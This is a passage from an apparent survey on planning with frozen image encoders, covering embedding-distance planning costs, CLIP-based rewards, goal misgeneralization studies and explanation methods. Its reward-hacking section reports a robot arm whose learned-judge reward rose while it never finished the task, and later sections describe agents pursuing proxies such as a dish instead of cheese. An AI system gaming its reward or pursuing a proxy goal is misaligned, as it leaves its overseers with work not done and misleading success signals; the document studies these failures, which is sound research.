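A builder can check for this problem before running the planner by computing the distance from each frame to the last frame in recordings of successful attempts. If the distance rises and doesn't fall back to its earlier level within the number of steps the planner looks ahead, the planner is likely to stall there.

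The fault doesn't make every planner fail. DINO-WM solved 96% of its wall trials with the plain distance, while the I-JEPA planner solved 54% of its DotWall trials. The two tests used different encoders, world models and sets of goals, so we can't attribute the gap to the encoder alone.

### An adapter trained on the planner's own attempts

Mylonas and Spyropoulos left the encoder and the world model unchanged and added a small network, the *adapter*, that transforms embeddings just before the planner compares them. The adapter processes each patch embedding of the prediction and the goal image separately. It initially leaves the embeddings unchanged, so the planner starts with the plain I-JEPA distance.

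The adapter learns from the order of events. If an attempt reached the goal, its later frames were probably closer to success than its earlier ones. Let *c* be the adapted cost and *m* a small margin. For each pair of frames, training reduces

max(0, *m* + *c*(later frame) − *c*(earlier frame)).

Suppose *m* is 0.1 and the earlier frame has a cost of 0.50. If the later frame has a cost of 0.55, the penalty is 0.15. If its cost is 0.35, the penalty is 0 and the pair produces no update. A successful attempt may include a detour, so some pairs are wrong. To reduce these errors, the researchers cut out loops in which the ball returned to a place it had already visited.

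Failed attempts also provide some pairs. The system compares sampled frames with successful routes to the same goal, and treats a frame as better if it closely resembles several of them. This comparison uses the current adapter, so errors in the adapter can affect its training data.

This procedure needs successful attempts, and with the plain distance the planner can produce them only for nearby goals, so the curriculum begins with starting positions close to the goal. The planner makes its attempts, the adapter trains on them, and the planner uses the improved cost function in the next round. After three rounds, the starting area widens for the next stage. In DotWall, the curriculum had eight stages and 12 training goals, and 5,721 of the 6,121 attempts succeeded.

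The table compares the two costs on goals that the adapter had not trained on. Everything else about the planner was the same.

| Test cases | Plain distance | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all | 27 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| DotWall, goal in the same room | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| DotWall, goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| PointMaze, all | 41 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| PointMaze, goal around the central wall | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

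In DotWall, the adapted planner solved every case the original solved and 22 more. The PointMaze result is less certain because the net gain is only seven cases. In both mazes, most of the improvement came from goals that required a detour.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos also moved the wall and the doorway without retraining the adapter. They took pairs of positions and checked how often the one with the shorter legal route also had the lower cost. When both positions were across the wall from the goal, the plain distance was right for 48.5% of pairs, no better than chance, while the adapted cost was right for 77.1%. They did not run the planner in the new layouts, so the effect on success there is unknown.

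The method needs a signal for when an attempt succeeds and a way to start attempts at chosen distances from the goal. This is manageable for a ball with two coordinates, where ten starting values per coordinate give 100 positions. For an arm with seven joints, ten values per joint give ten million.

### Position is in the embedding, but the distance obscures it

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, looked more closely at why the distance fails. The experiments use TwoRoom, an environment that again has two rooms joined by a door. LeWorldModel (LeWM) trains its encoder and world model together on recordings of this environment, then freezes both for planning. A general-purpose encoder such as DINOv2, by contrast, is not trained on the environment.

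The planner reached goals 25 steps away in 94% of 50 trials and goals 100 steps away in 26%. Singh then compared the distance between embeddings with the true distance between positions.

| True distance | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The embedding distance rises quickly, levels off at a true distance of about 80 and then falls slightly. Far from the goal, it gives the planner almost no guidance, and moving away can lower the cost. In 26 of the 37 failed trials with distant goals, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

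The world model was not the main problem. Its error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved, and the agent planned at most 25 steps ahead. The embedding also preserved the position, which a linear probe recovered with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and an average error of 1.7 units.

As with the probes described earlier, being able to read a fact from an embedding doesn't mean that distances between embeddings reflect it. The distance here adds up the differences across all 192 numbers, not just along the directions that encode position.

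Singh replaced the cost and left both networks unchanged. One new cost uses the probe to turn each embedding into a position and measures the distance between positions. The other is a small network that predicts how many steps separate two situations. It learned from pairs of frames from the same recording, so it needed no position labels.

The middle column below gives the average cost for pairs of positions on opposite sides of the wall, divided by the average cost for pairs in the same room. The pairs compared are the same straight-line distance apart.

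| Planning cost | Opposite sides / same room | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 1.00 | 88% |
| Predicted number of steps | 1.24 | 98% |

The predicted number of steps correlates less strongly with straight-line distance than the decoded positions do (0.82 against 0.99), but it gives the best plans because it includes the detour through the door. It is also closer to the standard of likeness described earlier. Discounting makes a situation worth less the more steps it is from the goal, so ranking situations by number of steps also ranks them by value.

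The best measure of distance to the goal depended on the model's weights. With the original LeWM weights, planning reached 14% of distant goals using the plain distance between embeddings, 70% using decoded positions and only 34% using the predicted number of steps. Singh attributes this to the original world model's less accurate predictions. The step-counting network was trained on embeddings of real images, and its average error rose from 10.4 steps to 18.0 when it was applied to predicted embeddings during planning.

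That explanation is incomplete. The 34% comes from a version that Singh had retrained on both real and predicted embeddings. Its error on predicted embeddings was 8.2 steps, lower than the 12.9 steps of the network that achieved 98% on Singh's own weights. The retrained version may still have scored lower because its retraining used recorded actions, while the planner also tries actions unlike any in the recordings. A linear probe may make fewer extreme errors on such unfamiliar predictions.

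Singh also compared four sets of weights. The planner reached more of the distant goals when the embedding distance tracked true distance better. Singh adds that the planner did better when predictions were less accurate, but the figures don't fully support this, since the original weights had larger prediction errors than Singh's main model and reached fewer goals.

All of these results come from one environment, with one training run for each set of weights. They show that a planner can fail even when its embedding contains the right information, but not how often this happens with general-purpose encoders. The DotWall and PointMaze experiments are more direct evidence about such encoders because they used a public I-JEPA model that had not been trained on the mazes.

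### Other ways to repair the cost

Several other groups tried to improve LeWM's planning in 2026 without retraining its networks. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the embeddings lie near a curved surface. Such a surface can be like a rolled-up sheet of paper, where two points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the paper. Straight-line distance can therefore make a faraway situation appear close to the goal.

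They measure distance to the goal along the surface. Before planning, they encode a sample of recorded images and link two embeddings if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The cost of a predicted outcome is the length of the shortest chain of links from it to the goal. If the outcome and the goal are already close neighbours, the cost is the plain distance between them, which is reliable over short ranges.

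With the most distant goals, success rose from 27% to 95% in TwoRoom and from 81% to 100% on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm. The gains were smaller on the tasks that involve moving objects, from 35% to 51% for handling a cube and from 13% to 28% for pushing a T-shaped block.

You et al. then replaced the world model with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was exact. At the longest distance in TwoRoom, the planner reached 19 of 100 goals with the plain cost and all 100 with the new cost. Searching four times as many candidate plans raised the plain-cost planner's success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

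The method still depends on the encoder separating situations that differ in ways that matter to the task. For example, as You and colleagues point out, a gripper a few millimetres from a cube can't lift it, while one that has closed around it can. If both situations have nearly the same embedding, the chain between them is short, and the planner may stop just before the grasp. The goals in the tests also came from the recordings used to train the world model, so the tests don't measure how well the method works in unfamiliar scenes.

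Liu and colleagues changed the target instead of the distance. Their planner searches its recordings for a stretch that begins with an image like the current one and ends with one like the goal. It then aims for the frame five steps into that stretch. For a planner that looks five actions ahead, this raised the average success rate over four tasks from 9.2% to 59.8%.

That baseline is unusually weak. LeWM's standard planner, which looks 25 actions ahead, reached 26.6% of the same goals. Much of the success also came from the recordings. Copying the actions from the closest recorded stretch succeeded 83.0% of the time. When the researchers first pushed the agent off its usual starting position, copying succeeded 65.6% of the time, while using the world model to choose among eight recorded sequences succeeded 72.3% of the time. The planner also needed a rough estimate of how many steps away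 the goal was.

Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, keep the plain distance but measure it along fewer directions. They fit a linear rule that predicts each embedding from the previous one, then keep only the directions in which the prediction is most certain, on the assumption that the others mostly contain noise. With a ten-step planning horizon, the success rate rose from 60% to 97% in TwoRoom and from 42% to 97% in a U-shaped maze. The gains were smaller with a five-step horizon, and there was little or no gain on Reacher and the two object-moving tasks with either horizon.

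This method may not work with general-purpose encoders because it relies on a term in LeWM's training that gives the embeddings a bell-shaped distribution. Jang and Ryoo trained a version of LeWM without that term, and its success rate was 52% with or without the restriction. Before trying the method on I-JEPA or DINOv2, a builder would have to check whether their embeddings have a suitable structure.

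All four repairs have results for TwoRoom, but the distances to the goals and the planner settings differ, so the table can't be used to rank them.

| Study | What replaces the plain cost | TwoRoom success | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Predicted number of steps | 26% → 98% | Recordings in order and accurate predictions |
| You and colleagues | Shortest chain of neighbours | 27% → 95% | Recorded images that cover the space |
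| Liu and colleagues | Distance to a nearby recorded frame | 2% → 47% | A recorded route like the one required |
| Jang and Ryoo | Distance along predictable directions | 60% → 97% | Embeddings with a suitable structure |

For a robot that has to grasp or push things, these results are all less encouraging than the maze results. A builder who has recordings of similar tasks could start with nearby targets, which gave the largest gain at pushing the block. The planner with nearby targets reached 70% of those distant goals, compared with 7% for the standard planner.

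### Rewards from a picture and a sentence

The goal can also be a sentence if the encoder handles both text and images, as CLIP does. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated humanoid with sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". After each step, CLIP embeds an image of the scene, and the reward is the cosine similarity between that embedding and the sentence's. The agent learns by trial and error to increase this reward, while CLIP's weights stay fixed.

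The similarity depends on much more than the pose, including the background and the robot's appearance. To reduce the influence of these other features, Rocamonde and colleagues added a neutral description, "a humanoid robot". The embeddings of this description and the goal description define a line, and the system moves the image's embedding part of the way toward that line before scoring it. Changes along the line, which runs from a generic robot to a kneeling one, then affect the score more than changes in other directions. This brought the reward closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models.

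Even without the neutral sentence, the humanoid learned five of the eight poses Rocamonde and colleagues tried, including kneeling and the splits. For each pose, they took the version with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, and one of the researchers judged its success. The version trained to put its hands on its hips succeeded 64% of the time, and the one trained to cross its arms never did. Both poses look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP can't detect the difference. The humanoid never stood on one leg either, but its round feet may make that impossible.

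Larger CLIP models gave better rewards. The humanoid learned to kneel in every trial with the largest public model of the time but never with three smaller ones, even though the reward's agreement with human labels improved gradually from one model to the next. A slightly less accurate reward may therefore cause an agent to fail at the task entirely.

The simulation's appearance also affected success on the same task. With the original graphics, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of trials. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. The more realistic images were closer to the photographs CLIP had learned from.

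In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) turned the similarity into a yes-or-no reward. Their system compares the image with the sentence for the current goal and with sentences for other goals, then converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the current goal's probability passes a threshold. The choice of other sentences affects the reward, because one sentence must get the highest probability even when the agent has achieved none of the goals.

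The tests used a simulated house and an emulated Android phone. Larger CLIP models, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents in the house. On the phone, a prompt describing the result, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than the instruction "Open [TASK]".

### What happens when an agent optimizes the errors

A reward can be right for most images and still be a poor objective, because the agent searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose only 1% of wrong outcomes score better than the correct one. If a planner compares 300 independent wrong outcomes, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them scores better than the correct one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). An agent that learns by trial and error runs a similar risk over thousands of attempts. When it finds such an outcome, it learns from the high reward to return there, a failure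 known as *reward hacking*.

The direct evidence for this with CLIP similarity is limited. Baumli and colleagues found a steady gap between the CLIP reward and the true one, but they did not see the true reward fall as the CLIP reward kept rising. Longer training might have changed that. Rocamonde and colleagues did not test how well their reward withstands optimization, and left that to future work. But their arms-crossed agent shows that the behaviour with the highest similarity found in training may never achieve the task. This doesn't settle whether such an agent has learned a wrong goal or merely failed to learn the right one.

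The clearest example of reward hacking comes from a different kind of reward, in which a vision-language model is given a video and outputs, in words or numbers, whether the task is complete. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward to train a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. The model often marked the task as complete too early. The arm's reward kept rising during training, but the arm never completed the task.

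A model that answers questions may also use an image encoder, but its answer is not a distance between two embeddings. Its errors can come from how it interprets the instruction as well as from what the encoder misses, so this result doesn't measure how easily an agent can exploit CLIP similarity. Gumbsch and colleagues also tested RoboCLIP, which rewards a robot when the embedding of its video resembles that of a demonstration. The robot had no meaningful success on four simulated tasks, which could be because it exploited the reward or because the reward gave it no useful guidance.

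The builder can fix a similarity score by changing the encoder, the distance or the goal's embedding, and a written judgement by spelling out what counts as success. Gumbsch and colleagues used a second model to rewrite the judge's instruction after comparing its answers with three demonstrations. On clips from the demonstrations of picking up and placing a can, false reports of success fell from 26.1% to 0%. The stricter judge missed 31.2% of the real successes, but the robot learned the task better than with the original instruction.

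## Whether a mismatched similarity can give an agent the wrong goal

The humanoid never crossed its arms. An observer would have to look at what it did instead to tell whether it had learned a wrong goal or just failed to learn the right one.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear demonstration of this difference in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple platform game called CoinRun. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin, which ends the level. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin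 and ran to the end of the level.

When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went after the coin far more often. A little variation in training doesn't always have such a large effect. In a maze game, the researchers trained one agent with the cheese always in the top right corner and others with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

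The CoinRun agent has two heads that read the same image encoder. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates the value of each situation, which guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The actor reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the actor had learned something like "keep moving right", and the critic something like "be next to the wall". Because both heads used the same encoder, the encoder can't have determined the goal alone.

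### A test for a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent was heading for a particular square, with occasional random moves. The second is that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever lay directly ahead of it. The test calculates the probability of the path for every possible target square and averages the results, then does the same for every possible rule. An agent has a wrong goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but its paths are more probable under the first explanation than under the second.

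The researchers tried this on scripted paths in a grid of 20 by 20 squares.

| Behaviour | Probability that the path was goal-directed |
|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal was in training | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorized route | 0.0674 |

These are easy cases, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. For CoinRun, the researchers counted outcomes instead. They treated dying or getting stuck as lost competence, and reaching the end without the coin as a wrong goal. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than such an agent would, so the coin had some influence.

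A builder can use the same kind of count to test the household robot in a building where some blue rooms have locked doors and some red rooms have open ones. Each trial ends with the robot at the open door, at the locked door in a blue room, or at neither. Many trials ending at neither suggest that the robot has lost competence. The builder should vary the layout so that the blue room isn't always the nearest.

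An encoder could contribute to a wrong goal in three ways, and each leaves different traces in behaviour.

### The goal and the proxy collide

Suppose a robot earns a reward for fetching keys, and its encoder gives keys and balls the same embedding. A room with a key on the left and a ball on the right then has the same embedding as a room with the two swapped. The robot has to behave the same way in both rooms, so if it goes left, it brings back the key from one and the ball from the other. Across such pairs, exactly half the objects it fetches will be keys, so its goal is in effect to fetch a key or a ball.

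To confirm this, the builder swaps the two objects and checks that the robot's route stays the same. The robot should also go straight to a ball when there is no key in the room. If the builder trains a new head on rooms that contain both objects, the robot should still go to the key half the time.

An incompetent robot would wander or drop things even in a room with only a key. A 50% success rate can't distinguish incompetence from a wrong goal, because a robot that fetches the key half the time and nothing otherwise gets the same score as one that fetches the key half the time and the wrong object otherwise.

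A collision makes the robot indifferent between the goal and the proxy. If the robot clearly prefers balls to keys, it must either be able to tell them apart or be following some other cue, such as where balls usually lie.

### The proxy is the easier feature to use

The encoder may represent both the goal and the proxy but give the proxy a much larger scale, as with the household robot that heads for blue rooms.

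Here the robot should consistently prefer a locked door in a blue room to an open door in a red room, even when the open door is closer, and it should reach the locked door efficiently. A probe can detect from the embedding whether a door is locked, and a new head trained on rooms that break the original pairing of wall colour and lock state chooses the open door. The builder can also scale down the embedding direction that encodes wall colour and retrain the head on the original data. If the preference weakens or reverses, the feature's scale was at least part of the cause.

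If the robot has only lost competence, it will be bad at reaching both kinds of door. A builder who sees only the lower success rate might give the robot more practice in the same building, which would strengthen its preference for blue rooms.

### The embedding distance defines the goal

When a user sets the goal with a picture, the objective can be wrong before training starts. The test is to compare the latent planning cost of the situation the agent ended in with that of the situation the user meant.

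If the agent's result is closer to the goal by the learned distance than the intended result is, the agent followed its objective, and the objective was wrong. One example is the robot that opens the curtains instead of unlocking the door, provided it had time for only one. If the intended result is closer, the agent's search or predictions failed.

By this test, the planner that Mylonas and Spyropoulos saw fail to reach goals behind a wall had the right goal, because being at the goal would have had the lowest cost.

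The risk of a wrong objective is greater when the agent can't reach any situation that matches the goal exactly. For example, the user may have photographed the goal in different light or in another room, or described it in words. An unintended result can then be closer to the goal's embedding than the intended result is.

### What 298 maze agents preferred

If features with a larger scale have more influence on what an agent learns to value, its preferences should extend in a regular way to objects it has never encountered. Brown and Young (2026) tested this prediction in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

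The agents moved through randomly generated 8 by 8 mazes, which they saw as images. Each trained for 3 million steps to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and many then trained for another 3 million steps on a second object. For 190 of the 298 agents, some training mazes also contained an object that gave no reward.

Brown and Young then tested each agent on 24 objects, which combined four colours with six shapes. For each of the 276 pairs of objects, the agent ran through 100 mazes containing both, and the researchers recorded which one it reached first, if either.

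Most of these objects had played no part in a given agent's training, so the agent might have chosen between them erratically. To check, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties where the agent's preference was smaller than 10 percentage points, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often. The agents had therefore learned fairly consistent preferences that their training had never specified, although they typically didn't pursue most of the objects.

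Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on a red cross mainly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red things. Langosco and colleagues also found a preference for colour. Their agent, trained on a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. So it isn't safe to assume that agents generally follow either shape or colour.

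### How one goal gives value to other objects

Brown and Young explain these preferences with a small mathematical model. Let *g* be a list of ten numbers that describes the training goal, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. Let *o* describe another object in the same way. The model gives an object the value

*o* · *Sw*,

where *w* is a list of ten numbers that training changes and *S* is a fixed table of ten rows and ten columns. The higher an object's value, the more likely the agent is to go to it.

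Training on *g* raises the goal's value until it levels off at some number *c*. Each step changes *w* in the direction that raises the goal's value fastest, which is *S*ᵀ*g* (*S*ᵀ is *S* with its rows and columns exchanged). If *w* starts at zero, it must therefore end as a multiple of this direction, *w* = *aS*ᵀ*g*. Now write *M* for *SS*ᵀ. The goal's value is *a*(*g* · *Mg*), and setting this equal to *c* gives *a* = *c* / (*g* · *Mg*). The value of any other object is then

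*c* (*o* · *Mg*) / (*g* · *Mg*).

Training on one goal raises another object's value in proportion to their similarity under *M*. This is the kernel formula for a linear head trained on one example, with the kernel given by *M*.

Each diagonal entry of *M* gives the strength of a single feature, and each off-diagonal entry measures how far training on one feature affects the value of another.

| Feature | Strength |
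|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus sign | 6.12 |
| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
| Black | 1.59 |

The similarity between two objects is the sum of the four entries that link the features of one to the features of the other. For a red cross and itself, the entries are 4.52 for red, 8.88 for the cross, and −0.41 twice for the link between red and the cross, which add up to 12.57. For a red cross and a blue cross, the sum is 7.87. Training on the red cross should therefore give the blue cross 7.87 / 12.57 = 0.63 of the red cross's value. The next table gives this share for other objects.

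| Trained on | Same shape in blue | Red plus sign | Blue plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.63 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Red diamond | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The formula reproduces the difference between the two agents. After training on the red cross, the shape carries over better than the colour, and after training on the red diamond, the colour carries over better than the shape. These shares are approximate because the fitted model starts slightly below zero and takes a limited number of steps.

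Some of the other entries would surprise a person. A diamond and a hollow diamond have a similarity of about 0, but a diamond and a circle have a similarity of 1.28, and a ring and a hollow diamond 0.73. These agents seem to have grouped filled shapes with filled ones and outlines with outlines. Whether a shape is filled may be the most visible difference when each object is only 16 by 16 pixels.

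Brown and Young fitted *M*, along with two other numbers, so that the model's predictions matched the choices of all the agents, rather than reading *M* from the agents' embeddings. The test is how well one shared table predicts an agent's preference from its training history alone. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% or 88% of the clear cases, depending on how the calculation treats mazes where the agent reached neither object. A table fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the preferences of agents with two goals much better than chance.

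The model also explains why an old goal can persist after retraining. Training on a second goal changes *w* only along that goal's direction. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept a strong preference for blue things and diamonds. When two goals share a feature, the agent already places some value on the second before training on it, so it has less to learn. Agents that trained on a red diamond before a red cross ended up valuing the cross shape much less than agents that trained only on the red cross. A builder who moves a robot to a new task should therefore consider starting with a fresh head.

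Every network started with random weights and learned its encoder and policy together, so none of these encoders was frozen. *M* therefore reflects both what this type of network learns easily and what training made it represent. Each training history had only one run. With a frozen encoder and a linear head, a builder could calculate the kernel before training and then check whether it predicts the agent's preferences.

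### Six copies of a dish

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) changed the representation directly. A simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze that also contains a dish. In most training mazes the cheese lies on the dish, so going to the dish earns the same reward. In the test mazes the two are usually apart, and reaching either one ends the attempt.

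The agent's input is a stack of grids that mark where things are. The walls, the mouse and the cheese have one grid each. The dish has several identical grids, six in the main experiments. The extra copies contain no new information, but they make the dish a larger part of the input.

A linear head illustrates how a mismatched similarity could affect the goal an agent learns. When several inputs always agree, the minimum-norm solution gives them equal weights. If the dish and the cheese have one grid each, each contributes half of the output. If the dish has six grids and the cheese still has one, the dish contributes 6/7, or 86%. The real agents are deeper networks, so this calculation indicates only the likely direction of the effect.

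When one grid represented the dish, agents trained on randomly drawn mazes were fairly good at going for the cheese, even if few of those mazes had separated it from the dish. Extra grids for the dish made these agents significantly more likely to pursue the dish. They were still competent, since in the main experiments they did well when the cheese was on the dish and reliably reached the dish when it wasn't.

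Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents with methods that estimate the agent's *regret* in each maze, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it earned. The methods then train the agent more often on mazes with high regret. An agent that heads for the dish has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so it trains on those mazes increasingly often. Agents trained this way did about equally well however many grids represented the dish.

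Two theorems support the contrast. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent is within ε of the best average reward. If the share of revealing mazes is no larger than ε, an agent that always pursues the proxy can meet this threshold. For example, with ε = 0.01 and revealing mazes making up 0.5% of the total, ordinary training can't rule out a dish-seeking agent. By the second theorem, an agent whose worst regret is within ε of the smallest possible is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of mazes.

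In practice, agents trained on random mazes in this game needed about 1% of the mazes to be revealing, and about 10% in two other games. Longer training helped a little. With 0.1% revealing mazes, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, agents trained for 1,500 million steps still did worse than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million.

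The regret-based methods can't undo a collision either. They also need a correct reward in the revealing mazes and a way to find or build such mazes. When the training set contained none, they succeeded only if they could edit mazes in ways that separated the cheese from the dish.

This is good evidence that a representation can influence an agent's goal when the training data barely distinguish the goal from the proxy, and that the right data can override that influence. But the researchers varied the raw input to a network that learned its own features, so the size of the effect may differ for a frozen encoder.

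### Learning people's values from a fixed similarity table

A study with text seems to be the closest anyone has come to swapping a frozen encoder. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. People rated how ethical each action was on a scale from 0 to 100, and other people rated how similar the actions were to one another.

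Each agent received a table of similarities between actions, produced by one of 20 language or embedding models. It couldn't change the table and learned only how to turn the similarities into predicted ratings. In the learning phase, the agent made 1,000 choices, each from a set of options drawn at random from the same 25 actions. After each choice, it received the chosen action's rating with a little noise. It then chose among the other 25 actions without learning further. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each table.

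The tables' rank correlations with people's similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Agents with more human-like tables chose better among the new actions. A table's agreement with people correlated at 0.63 with the average rating of the chosen actions and at −0.69 with the number of bad actions (those rated below 50). Both correlations were stronger, at 0.77 and −0.77, when the researchers compared only the similarities between old and new actions. That makes sense, because an agent has to use those similarities to apply what it learned to new actions.

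The results in the learning phase were weaker. More human-like tables correlated with higher average ratings (0.36) but also with slightly more bad actions (0.14). Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents chose more actions rated just below 50 and far fewer rated near 0.

The same pattern held for the average ratings of new actions on eight other values, including honesty and fairness. It didn't hold for difficulty, where the correlation was −0.24. The researchers suspect that people differ too much in what they find difficult.

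As a control, they compared people's own similarity ratings with a table based only on how many characters each description contained.

| Similarity table | Average rating while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average rating, new actions | Bad choices, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length of description | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |

When the reward was the length of the description instead of its morality, the length table did better in the learning phase, averaging 80.4 compared with 70.2. It did slightly worse on new actions, at 44.3 compared with 48.3, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to how the actions happened to split between the two phases. A human-like similarity is therefore useful for learning human values, but other tasks may need a different one.

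The evidence is less precise than the reported significance levels suggest. The study reports p-values below 0.0001 even for correlations of about 0.13, which is possible only if the analysis counts individual runs as separate data points. There were only 20 tables to compare, and a correlation of 0.13 in a sample that small could easily be chance. The correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 are still large enough to take seriously.

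The more important gap is that the study never tested whether the agents had learned a different goal. An agent that chooses a bad action may not know which actions are good, or it may be consistently choosing the most enjoyable ones. People rated the same 50 actions on all ten values, so researchers could use those ratings to check whether another value better explains the choices of the agents trained on morality.

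### An experiment that would settle it

A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that changes only the frozen encoder and then measures which goal the agent pursues, although one may exist. The closest studies using images measure success instead. Srivastava and colleagues gave the same learner three frozen encoders and counted only how often it found the object. *Ego Guidance* (2026) compares six encoders whose features a robot policy learns to predict. Average success under changed conditions ranged from 60.0% to 76.2%, but these rates don't show whether a robot that failed reached for the wrong object or dropped the right one.

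The maze with the cheese and the dish would suit such an experiment if the researchers drew it as ordinary pictures. They would need to control the following:

1. **The data.** Every agent learns from the same recorded attempts. Agents that gathered their own experience would visit different places depending on their encoder, and the data would no longer be the same.
2. **The head.** Every agent has a head of the same design, with the same set of random starting weights. The embeddings need the same number of dimensions and the same average length.
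3. **The encoders.** Four public encoders would show whether the choice matters in practice, but they differ in many ways at once. The researchers should therefore also make four edited copies of one encoder, stretching or shrinking only the direction that represents the dish.
4. **The reward.** Half the agents learn to reach the cheese and half the dish. Otherwise, an encoder that makes dishes easier to find in general would look like one that causes a wrong goal.
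5. **The share of revealing mazes.** Separate groups train with the cheese and dish apart in 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the mazes.

Before training, the researchers would calculate the kernel and use it to predict each agent's preference. After training, they would test the agents in mazes where the two objects are separate and equally far from the agent, then swap the objects and test again. They would also test the agents in mazes with only one object. In each maze, they would record whether the agent reached the goal, the proxy or neither.

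| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Choices follow the predicted preferences, and stretching the dish direction makes agents choose the dish more often | The encoder's similarity influences the goal |
| Public encoders lead to different choices, but the edited copies don't | Some other property of the encoder matters |
| Agents with every encoder prefer the same object | The head or the training data decides |
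| Encoders differ only in how often agents reach neither object | The encoder affects competence but not the goal |
| Encoders differ at 0% revealing mazes but not at 1% | A few revealing examples can overrule the encoder |

If the share of trials in which an agent chooses the proxy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across runs, about ten runs per group would be enough to detect a 20-point difference between two encoders. Testing every combination of eight encoders, two rewards and four shares of revealing mazes would then take 640 runs. One run on random mazes took Abdel Sadek and colleagues about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor, so the whole experiment would take about 430 processor-hours, roughly a third of what their main experiments used. The researchers would need to compute each encoder's embeddings only once, because the recordings are fixed.

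## Explaining decisions by similar cases and named concepts

Testing an agent's goal takes many trials, but someone supervising a robot often only wants to know why it took a particular action. Many methods explain the action using the agent's own embeddings, either by showing a past case with a similar embedding or by naming a concept that the embedding represents. The encoder therefore shapes the explanation as well as the behaviour.

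An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what caused the decision, and *understandable* if a person can see the similarity it relies on. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other.

### A stop at an unlocked door

Suppose the household robot stops at an unlocked door in a red room and goes to fetch the key. It uses the earlier encoder, in which changing the lock moves the embedding by 0.02 and changing the wall color moves it by 0.30. The builder looks up the nearest stored case and finds a locked door in a red room, 0.02 away, where the robot also fetched the key.

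The embeddings of the two photographs are close because the walls match, and the robot may fetch the key in every red room. Anyone who sees the photographs together will probably conclude instead that the robot thought the door was locked. Nobody can tell from the stored photograph which explanation is right, because it shows both a red wall and a locked door.

The builder can find out by changing the walls and the lock separately. Three explanations fit the original stop, and they predict different behaviour in the other scenes:

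| Scene | Only the walls count | Red walls or a locked door is enough | The robot takes this door to be locked, whatever its state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, unlocked (original) | fetches the key | fetches the key | fetches the key |
| Red, locked | fetches the key | fetches the key | fetches the key |
| Blue, unlocked | turns the handle | turns the handle | fetches the key |
| Blue, locked | turns the handle | fetches the key | fetches the key |

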